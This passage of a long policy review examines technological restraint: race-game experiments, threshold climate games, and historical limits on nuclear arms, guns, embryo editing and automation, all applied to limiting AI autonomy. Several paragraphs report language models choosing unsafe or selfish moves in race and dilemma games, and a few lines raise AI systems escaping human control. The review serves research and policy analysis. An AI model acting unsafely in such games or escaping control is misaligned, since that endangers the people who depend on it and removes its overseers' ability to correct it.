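At 10 per cent, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between always playing safe and always playing unsafe is an assurance game.

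Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and people in it played unsafe more often than people in the other two groups.

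All their other findings about behaviour are exploratory, because they looked for patterns after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest pattern is that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), equivalent to a rise from 50 to about 65 per cent. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other.

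The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice are about a quarter lower for each step a player is ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This effect is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113), and it reverses for players who have just played unsafe. In a simpler analysis that averages over all situations, being behind makes no clear difference. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, even the effect of the opponent's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). None of these figures establishes cause and effect, because players' earlier choices shaped both their opponents' behaviour and their own position.

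### Why a careful player has to respond

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies:

- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change.
- *Conditionally Safe* starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

Always Safe is never a Nash equilibrium in this model, because a rival can exploit it at little risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. A rival who plays unsafe once and safe afterwards wins by half a step with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and expects about 99 points instead of 59. A Conditionally Safe player would copy the unsafe move in the second round and draw level.

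With a maximum risk of 10 or 60 per cent, the only equilibria consist of the two strategies that start unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be Conditionally Safe, so everyone plays safe. The 90 per cent result depends on this game's particular rules. Against an opponent who always plays unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind, faces no risk and earns about 17 points in nine rounds, while playing unsafe from the start would produce a tie and an expected 7 points. If one company's disaster also harmed its rivals, staying just behind would not remove the risk.

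When players strongly favour copying successful strategies, the model predicts unsafe play in about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of choices at the three risk levels, far from what people did. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by assuming that success only weakly affects which strategies players copy and that players often switch strategy at random. The model shows how retaliation could support restraint, but the experiment gives little evidence that these four strategies describe real players.

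### Language models in the same games

Governments and companies may come to rely on AI systems for advice about rivals, or let them make some of the decisions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

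GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54 per cent of the time, almost as often as people, but it behaved differently. In a statistical model predicting the next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Each language model also tended to play in a narrow range of ways, while people varied widely.

The models' restraint depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

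A model can also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37.0 per cent of the time and correctly updated it after a move 22.2 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but the seven models were not given the same test, so their choices are weak evidence of deliberate strategy. Pham and colleagues treat all their results as exploratory.

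*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios. In one, a defence minister must either commit to verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. The models reached the best joint outcome in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas like this one, with rates ranging from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

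The models achieved the best outcome in only 57 per cent of assurance games, where restraint should be easier, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in them than in prisoner's dilemmas. Many models chose more selfishly when Cobben and colleagues stated the payoffs as numbers. Two governments could therefore receive opposite advice if they consulted different models or described the same rivalry in different words. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side improved results by 31 percentage points across all the games.

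### Groups facing a shared threshold

In the race, every unsafe choice adds to a danger that falls on one player. The biologist Manfred Milinski and his co-authors designed a game about climate change in which a group must avoid a shared disaster. Six people each receive €40 and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

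A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4, €20 or €36, depending on the version, so paying is clearly worthwhile only when the probability of disaster is 90 per cent. Even then, only about half the groups succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version.

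Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €20 in reserve and €11 for buying up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

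In other versions, the students did not know the size of the loss (anywhere from €10 to €20) or the threshold (anywhere from 100 to 200 chips). A spinning wheel set these values after the students had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
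| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Position of the threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold made higher proposals and pledges than those who did, but bought about half as much. Most of them bought less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold bought at least what they had pledged. Each of the two failures with a known threshold happened because one student broke a pledge.

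### How uncertainty about the threshold undermines restraint

If the threshold is known and everyone is contributing 15 chips, a student who holds back five of the expensive chips saves €5 but triggers the €15 loss. Each student therefore has a selfish reason to contribute if the others do, which makes this an assurance game.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, and each also receives €0.05 for the chip. The buyer spends €1 and gets back €0.20, while the group gains €2. The students would do best if they each bought 20 chips, which would leave each with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But each gains by leaving the purchase to others, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

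The same calculation shows how uncertain the threshold can be before restraint stops being worth its cost to each player. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, an additional expensive chip within that range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 cost only if w is less than about 16. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg reported an experiment with the same payoffs and several threshold ranges. The table combines this formula with their results, as Hurlstone, White and Newell describe them in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

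| Possible position of the threshold | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches it | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only where self-interest could support restraint, and even there fewer than half did so once the threshold was slightly uncertain.

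Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold. They gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and had them play ten rounds in groups of six. Groups whose contributions fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132.

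If the threshold had been $120 for everyone, 90 per cent of the groups that knew it would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain. The wider warning would have raised success from 30 to only 40 per cent, and the narrower one to 70 per cent. With ten groups in each version, the improvement from the narrower warning was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given that warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

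### A limit on AI when the danger point is disputed

Researchers disagree about where full autonomy begins, and they know even less about how capable and autonomous AI systems must be before people lose control of them. If no government knows where that point is, each can tell itself that one more step will probably be safe. It would keep the whole benefit but share the added risk with everyone else. The experiments suggest that governments in this position might agree on an ambitious goal, promise somewhat less, and then do less than they promised.

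The experiments also suggest that doubt about how bad a catastrophe would be harms cooperation less than doubt about where it begins. But even the smallest possible loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, €10, was large enough to make restraint worthwhile. No student had reason to believe that crossing the threshold would be harmless, as some AI developers believe of the autonomy threshold. The students also all knew the same range of possible thresholds, whereas a government convinced that the danger point is far away would see no benefit in stopping now, whatever its rivals believed.

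A very large potential loss could offset the uncertainty. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, restraint could have been sustained, according to the formula, with an uncertainty range almost 160 chips wide. Governments that feared extinction might hold back even with only a vague idea of where the danger lay, provided they thought their own restraint would noticeably reduce the danger.

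Negotiators can also set a precise limit in a treaty without knowing where the danger point is. To reproduce the success of the groups with a known threshold, the treaty would also need penalties that were nearly certain to follow a breach, because a country that went slightly past the agreed limit would not automatically suffer a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a similar approach for climate change, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside an agreement.

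AI may be harder to limit than emissions in one respect. In the threshold games, generous players can make up for a selfish one because only the total contribution matters. But if a single company could build a system that escaped control, restraint by others would not make up for it.

### How far the results carry over to states and firms

An experiment with small stakes can still show the effect of a rule. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups faced similar sums in every version, so the collapse in contributions must have come mainly from uncertainty about the threshold. The same effect is plausible among governments because the incentive behind it depends on the proportions of the sums, not their size. The rates themselves generalise much less well. People played unsafe 56 per cent of the time with a £2 prize, but this is little evidence of how often a company would cut safety for billions of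 dollars, or a government for military superiority.

Anonymity could bias the results in either direction. Players who would never meet again had no reputation to protect and could not punish one another after the game, as states and firms can. They also had no shareholders or voters demanding that they win. Players could see every choice their opponents made, at least afterwards, whereas a government may not know whether its rival is keeping to a limit.

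Each player in the AI race experiment faced a private risk, like a company whose faulty product would ruin only that company. The experiment left out the shared danger that could give rival states a reason for joint restraint. The threshold games included a shared disaster but no prize for getting ahead of the others. None of these experiments combined the prize with the shared disaster, as the AI race that most worries governments does.

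The games were also short. People in the race experiment took about 20 minutes to finish all their tasks, and the threshold games had at most ten rounds. A limit on AI autonomy would have to last for decades, through changes of government, new technology and new competitors.

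## Past cases of states and societies holding back a technology

Some limits on technology have lasted for decades or even centuries, although people had the means to break them. The best-known cases did not involve autonomous machines, and only the Amish case has much to do with the automation share. These cases are useful mainly as evidence of what keeps people from breaking a limit when they could.

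### States that could build a nuclear bomb

Making a nuclear weapon takes three steps: obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium, turning it into a bomb, and fitting the bomb to a missile or other delivery system. The first is by far the hardest. A state that could make nuclear weapons but hasn't is said to have *nuclear latency*. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book about such states, Fuhrmann (2024) therefore looks for plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. He finds that 33 countries have had these plants since the 1940s, while Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32. Only ten countries have built weapons.

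These totals make restraint look more common than it was. According to Lodgaard's review of Fuhrmann's book, 13 of the countries could produce only gram quantities of fissile material in laboratories. Another ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not arm themselves, and ten did. So half of the 20 countries that could make enough for a bomb went on to arm. That fraction still can't be read as the chance that a capable state will arm, because some governments built their plants only after deciding that they wanted a bomb.

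Under looser definitions, more states count as close to building nuclear weapons. Sagan (2010) criticises a claim by Greenpeace that 35 to 40 countries could build them within several months. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that any state with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce material for weapons. The number of parties near full AI autonomy likewise depends on where the observer sets the threshold.

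States can also benefit from stopping short of a bomb. Fuhrmann studied pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 and compared their votes at the United Nations. After one rival acquired the technology, the pair's positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years if it was not racing for a bomb, but 10 to 32 per cent less similar if it was. States that had the technology but did not race also had fewer international crises, while those that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack. A state that could arm within months thus gets some of the influence of a nuclear power, so it gains less by arming.

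This reward is not always enough. In the early 2000s North Korean officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and called it their deterrent, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. A government might likewise gain influence from being able to deploy autonomous AI quickly, but a company earns nothing from an agent it keeps switched off.

### Japan's position below the threshold

Japan has come closer than almost any other country to stopping permanently just below a threshold. Since 1967 its governments have pledged not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Yet Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, 8.6 tons of it in Japan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb,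 so the domestic stock alone could supply about 1,000 bombs.

Inspections would make a secret Japanese nuclear weapons programme risky, and Japan's alliance with the United States makes a bomb less necessary. The alliance probably matters a great deal. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan, which had no comparable protector, tested its own within three weeks. Japan did not respond to North Korea's tests by testing a bomb of its own.

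Japan's restraint still depends on what other countries do. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, surveyed Japanese strategic elites for the American think tank CSIS and found that most oppose acquiring nuclear weapons. Their views could shift if South Korea acquired the bomb or the United States reduced its military presence. In game theory terms, this resembles an assurance game in which an ally's guarantee helps keep confidence high.

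After almost 60 years, the pledge is under pressure. Muzaffar's *Japan says it’s time for ‘taboo-free’ discussions about acquiring nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Japan's defence minister wants to discuss nuclear policy "without taboos". The government plans to revise its main security documents by the end of 2026, and Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that it is considering an exception to the third part of the pledge. The exception could allow American nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, but it would not permit Japan to have its own. Most Japanese people support the existing bans, according to Kommersant's *Беспринципная политика* (2026). When a limit consists of several rules, the outermost rule can therefore weaken while the central one holds, which may give other countries some warning.

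### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

A much older Japanese case is more famous and more disputed. In a 1979 book, Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan had largely abandoned guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and gone back to the sword. He took this as proof that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, expressed doubt that a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove so much.

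Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. As Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*, peasants kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, restricted how people made and used guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes licensed workshops, registered weapons and checkpoints on the roads to the capital. In Sakai, a centre of gunmaking, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 or fewer a year by about 1700. Flintlocks, a newer kind of gun, were known in Japan from 1643 but never spread. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) gives Perrin some support by quoting Alexander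 Astroth's view that the shoguns deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation, and that peace alone did not make guns irrelevant.

Japan limited the development and use of guns more than their possession. Regional lords and armed villagers could both have broken the limit. The shoguns restrained the lords by making them spend long periods in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. A 1610 order threatened to annihilate any village whose people used guns, bows or spears to fight over land or water. According to Enomoto, lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and villages checked that a person was trustworthy before letting him have a gun. Peace made all this easier, because a lord with no enemy to fight lost little by keeping old weapons.

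Japan's limit ended under pressure from countries that had never accepted it. In 1853 an American naval squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate then had to let the regional domains rearm, and in 1868 a coalition led by two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew it. For two centuries, distance and foreign indifference had protected Japan while its weapons fell behind. A group of countries that limited AI could face the same pressure from any capable country outside the group, and AI develops so fast that a dangerous gap might open within months or years.

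### Cloning and editing human embryos

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned *reproductive cloning*, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was not binding, and the United States has no federal law against it. In 2002, the company Clonaid said it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence. Researchers in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning is probably possible in practice. Still, few people want a cloned child, the process often fails, and a deformed or dead baby would ruin the clinic responsible.

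*Heritable genome editing* changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants can inherit. It could remove the gene for a disease or, in principle, add an advantage. Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited its use to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke the limit anyway. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The public learned of it only after the twins were born, and a third edited child was born the next year. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime.

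The years after He Jiankui's breach are better evidence of stability than the years of restraint before it. He had given other clinics an example to copy and shown that pregnancies were possible, yet by late 2025 nobody had confirmed another birth of a gene-edited baby. He was disgraced and gained no patients or profit. Other clinics also lost nothing by not following him, since parents can usually avoid passing on a single-gene disease by having a clinic test several embryos and implant a healthy one.

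That balance could change if editing became safe and did something that testing could not. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing, and another, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct disease genes in embryos. Both presented their work as safety research, not as an immediate service for parents. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has to renew the ban every year. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium, which could end just as the technique became attractive.

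### Technology by rule among the Amish

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, judge technologies by their likely effect on the community. Each church district of roughly 20 to 40 households has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm before communion twice a year. Most districts forbid owning a car but allow members to ride in one. Many ban telephones in the house but permit one in a shed at the end of the lane. Workshops that may not use the public electricity grid often run their tools on compressed air.

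Any household could buy a car, and many would save time or money by doing so, but they couldn't hide it from their neighbours. A baptised member who refuses to give up a car can face excommunication and shunning, in which relatives and friends limit their dealings with them. A member who confesses and sells the car can return to good standing, so a breach is easy to reverse.

The Amish have kept some of their limits on technology for about a century while their population has doubled roughly every 20 years. About 85 per cent of their children choose to join the church as adults. The rest can leave for a society that permits what the church forbids, so the people who stay are those most willing to accept the rules. People who rejected a worldwide limit on AI would have nowhere to go, and would remain under it as opponents.

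Amish rules on technology have also changed over time. Mobile phones and solar panels have entered many districts, and in some large settlements most men now work in shops or construction instead of farming. The Amish adopt technology slowly and selectively rather than stopping at a fixed level. They also rely on the surrounding country for hospitals, roads, military defence and legal exemptions. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. A whole civilisation that limited its own technology would have no larger society to protect it.

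### How AI autonomy compares

The table compares the cases on five features that affect how long a limit lasts.

| Limit | Gain from defecting | Visibility of a breach | Capable actors | Outside protection | Can a breach be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Security, but little income | Fairly high | About 20 states so far | Strong for US allies | Rarely |
| Tokugawa guns | Small in peacetime | High for workshops, low for single guns | About 260 lords, many villages | Distance, until 1853 | Yes, by confiscation |
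| Cloning and embryo editing | Small so far | Low before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Hardly needed | Not for the child, but it need not spread |
| Amish rules | Moderate | Very high | Every household | Strong | Usually |
| AI autonomy | Probably large | High for big data centres, low for software | Few developers, very many users | None for a worldwide limit | Doubtful once others have copies |

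Economic gain is the biggest obstacle to holding back AI autonomy. Nuclear weapons earn their owners no income, and gunmakers had few customers in a country at peace. But companies would press for permission to give AI agents more autonomy, as they never did with nuclear weapons, even if agents added much less to growth than in Sytsma's simulations.

How easily inspectors can detect a breach depends on what the limit forbids. They can find a data centre large enough to train a leading model, much as they can find an enrichment plant. But they cannot see from outside whether a firm has stopped checking its AI agent's decisions. In this respect, a ban on training resembles the nuclear case, while a ban on autonomous use resembles embryo editing, where the breach came to light only afterwards.

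The number of capable actors matters because a limit has to hold for all of them. If each actor independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of crossing it in any year, the chance that none of n actors has crossed it after T years is 0.995^(nT). Over 50 years, this is 78 per cent for one actor, 8 per cent for ten and less than 1 per cent for 20. Few companies can train the most capable models, but any firm with access to one can build an agent around it.

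Whether a single breach matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and the effort to stop others has continued. A limit on AI agents meant to protect jobs could likewise still be useful after a few breaches, but a single breach might be enough to defeat a limit meant to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence.

AI falls between the past cases in how easily a breach can be reversed. A company can shut down an agent running on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Being able to reverse a breach also does not mean that anyone will. South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it. A worldwide limit differs most from its precedents in the protection available to those who hold back. Allies could shield a single country that held back, as the United States shields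 Japan, but only if some ally remained strong enough without crossing the threshold itself.

### Whether restraint is commoner than it looks

Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that trying to prevent very dangerous machines from being built is an obvious option that deserves serious thought. In his notes on the piece, Andy Matuschak summarises her case as being that people in AI have come to treat slowing down as impossible, even though safety concerns have slowed other technologies that were probably valuable, including some medical research.

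AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws on studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

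A technology can be worth trillions to the world without giving anyone in particular a strong incentive to build it. A company that cooled the planet could not easily charge everyone who benefited, whereas an AI agent that does an accountant's work has a customer from the first day. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that regulators will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear plants, because a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps recover the cost a few years later.

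Lists of past restraint are biased in both directions. A technology that nobody built leaves few records, so historians probably miss many cases. But people who look for examples of restraint tend to pick limits that held and omit those that collapsed early. They also count limits still in force as successes, though these may yet fail. An observer in 1850 would have counted Tokugawa gun control, then more than 200 years old, as a success. To estimate how often restraint works, researchers would need to list every serious attempt to limit a valuable technology and follow each one to its end.

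Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but chlorofluorocarbons are a closer test for AI because countries agreed to give up a profitable product. These gases, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased them out and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Manufacturers could accept this partly because they had substitutes to sell. For AI, the substitutes would be supervised and specialised systems, and a limit on autonomy would be much easier to keep if these earned nearly as much as the agents they replaced.

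## Where deployed automation has stopped and where it has not

In several fields, people have spent years choosing between machines they supervise and machines that act alone. Airliners, robotaxis, chess programs and weapons each do one kind of work, so none reaches Aguirre's autonomy threshold, even unsupervised. But these cases show whether people keep doing a task once a machine can do it, and why.

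### Two pilots in the cockpit

An airliner of the early 1950s could have five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. As instruments improved, airlines removed everyone but the pilots. The flight engineer went last, against strong resistance from pilots' unions, after a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly the new jets safely. Crews have stayed at two since, although autopilots now fly most of a typical journey and many airliners can land themselves.

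American and European rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Under a proposal called *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other rested, so the same crew could work longer flights. The European pilots' federation ECA opposes this and expects the industry to ask next for flights with a single pilot on board.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs), citing technical progress, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. As part of it, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used flight simulators to examine how a reduced crew affects workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and after equipment failures. The study ended in June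 2025 with EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the report's conclusion that nobody can currently show extended minimum-crew flights to be as safe as normal ones.

A lone pilot has no colleague to catch a mistake, and may fall ill or asleep. More than three quarters of the roughly 7,200 European pilots who answered an ECA survey reported "microsleeps" (Daleo 2026, *Survey*). ECA has an interest in that result, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower figure would matter if the other pilot were resting in bed.

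EASA has therefore paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants in cockpits before it reconsiders, including systems that monitor the pilot's health, manage workload and take over in an emergency. The two-pilot rule thus rests on a safety standard that better automation could meet. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is already moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

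The standard is hard to meet because airliners crash so rarely. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident in every five million. If a reduced crew had the same accident rate, the probability of n flights without a fatal accident would be e^(−n/5,000,000), which falls to 5 per cent at about 15 million flights. A regulator that wanted 95 per cent confidence from experience alone that reduced crews were at least as safe would need that many flights without a fatal accident, but could not allow those flights until it had that confidence. In practice it has to rely on simulators and component tests, and how much these prove is open to argument.

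Liability supports the two-pilot rule only while two pilots are safer than the computers that would replace them. On international flights under the Montreal Convention, an airline owes proven damages of up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured, even if it was not at fault, and usually more if it was negligent. It owes the same whether a pilot or a computer made the error, so if computers became safer than pilots, liability would give airlines a reason to remove the pilots.

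Unions would probably still resist smaller crews. In its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*, the transport workers' federation ITF calls them cost-cutting and demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. Cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers have joined the campaign (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). But unions lost the fight over the flight engineer once officials accepted that two people were enough. The two-pilot minimum has lasted for four decades, but in that time automation has been unable to replace the second pilot, or at least has not been proven able to, so nobody knows whether the minimum would survive if that obstacle were removed.

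Regulators can also restore a limit that they relaxed long ago. For 40 years the US Federal Aviation Administration let pilots fly some Cessna Citation jets alone, although the design called for two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the agency ended the exemption, which covered about 1,250 aircraft, in September 2026. The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. The decision is weak evidence about modern automation because these are old business jets.

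### From driver assistance to driverless taxis

Carmakers began with systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watch. But a person with nothing to do soon stops watching, a problem the two-pilot cockpit mostly avoids. When Google lent such cars to employees in 2013, cameras recorded them using their phones, and one fell asleep at motorway speed. Google then gave up on supervised driving and aimed to remove the driver.

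Its successor, the Alphabet company Waymo, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then its service had reached 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). Within one week that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

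People still do a small part of the work of running Waymo's driverless cars. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants respond to help requests from cars in confusing situations but do not steer them.

No federal law required a human driver in these cars, so it was mainly up to the states whether to require one. California requires one permit to operate without a driver and another to charge passengers, and since July 2026 its police have been able to issue notices to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. The state can also suspend permits, as it did with Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis a year later, while Waymo kept expanding. Waymo reports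 that its cars drove 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, with about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Regulators could accept such evidence because road crashes are common enough to count and a company can begin with a few cars in one suburb. In California and the other states that opened their roads, the main limit was how well the cars could drive, and it disappeared once they drove well enough.

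Some places still restrict automation that is already in use elsewhere. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. New York can hold out because a robotaxi in Phoenix takes no passengers from a taxi driver in Buffalo. A state that banned autonomous software agents would have less protection, because its companies would compete with firms elsewhere that used them. Cost may also slow the spread of robotaxis. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

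### Chess with and without a rule

Teams of people and chess programs had their most famous success in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in each position. By Gwern's account, this kind of human contribution had begun to fade by 2007, since people were in these teams only because they were useful.

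Chess tournaments between people are thriving, although a program on a phone can now beat the world champion. Organisers ban computer help and search players for devices. The ban holds because spectators and players value a contest between people, and a better move from a machine would be worth nothing to them. Korinek and Suh's model includes similar "nostalgic jobs", which people keep even though machines could do them. Few buyers of accounting services or software care in the same way whether a person did the work.

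### Human judgement over weapons

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and what kinds of target it may strike.

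In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement on autonomous weapons (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

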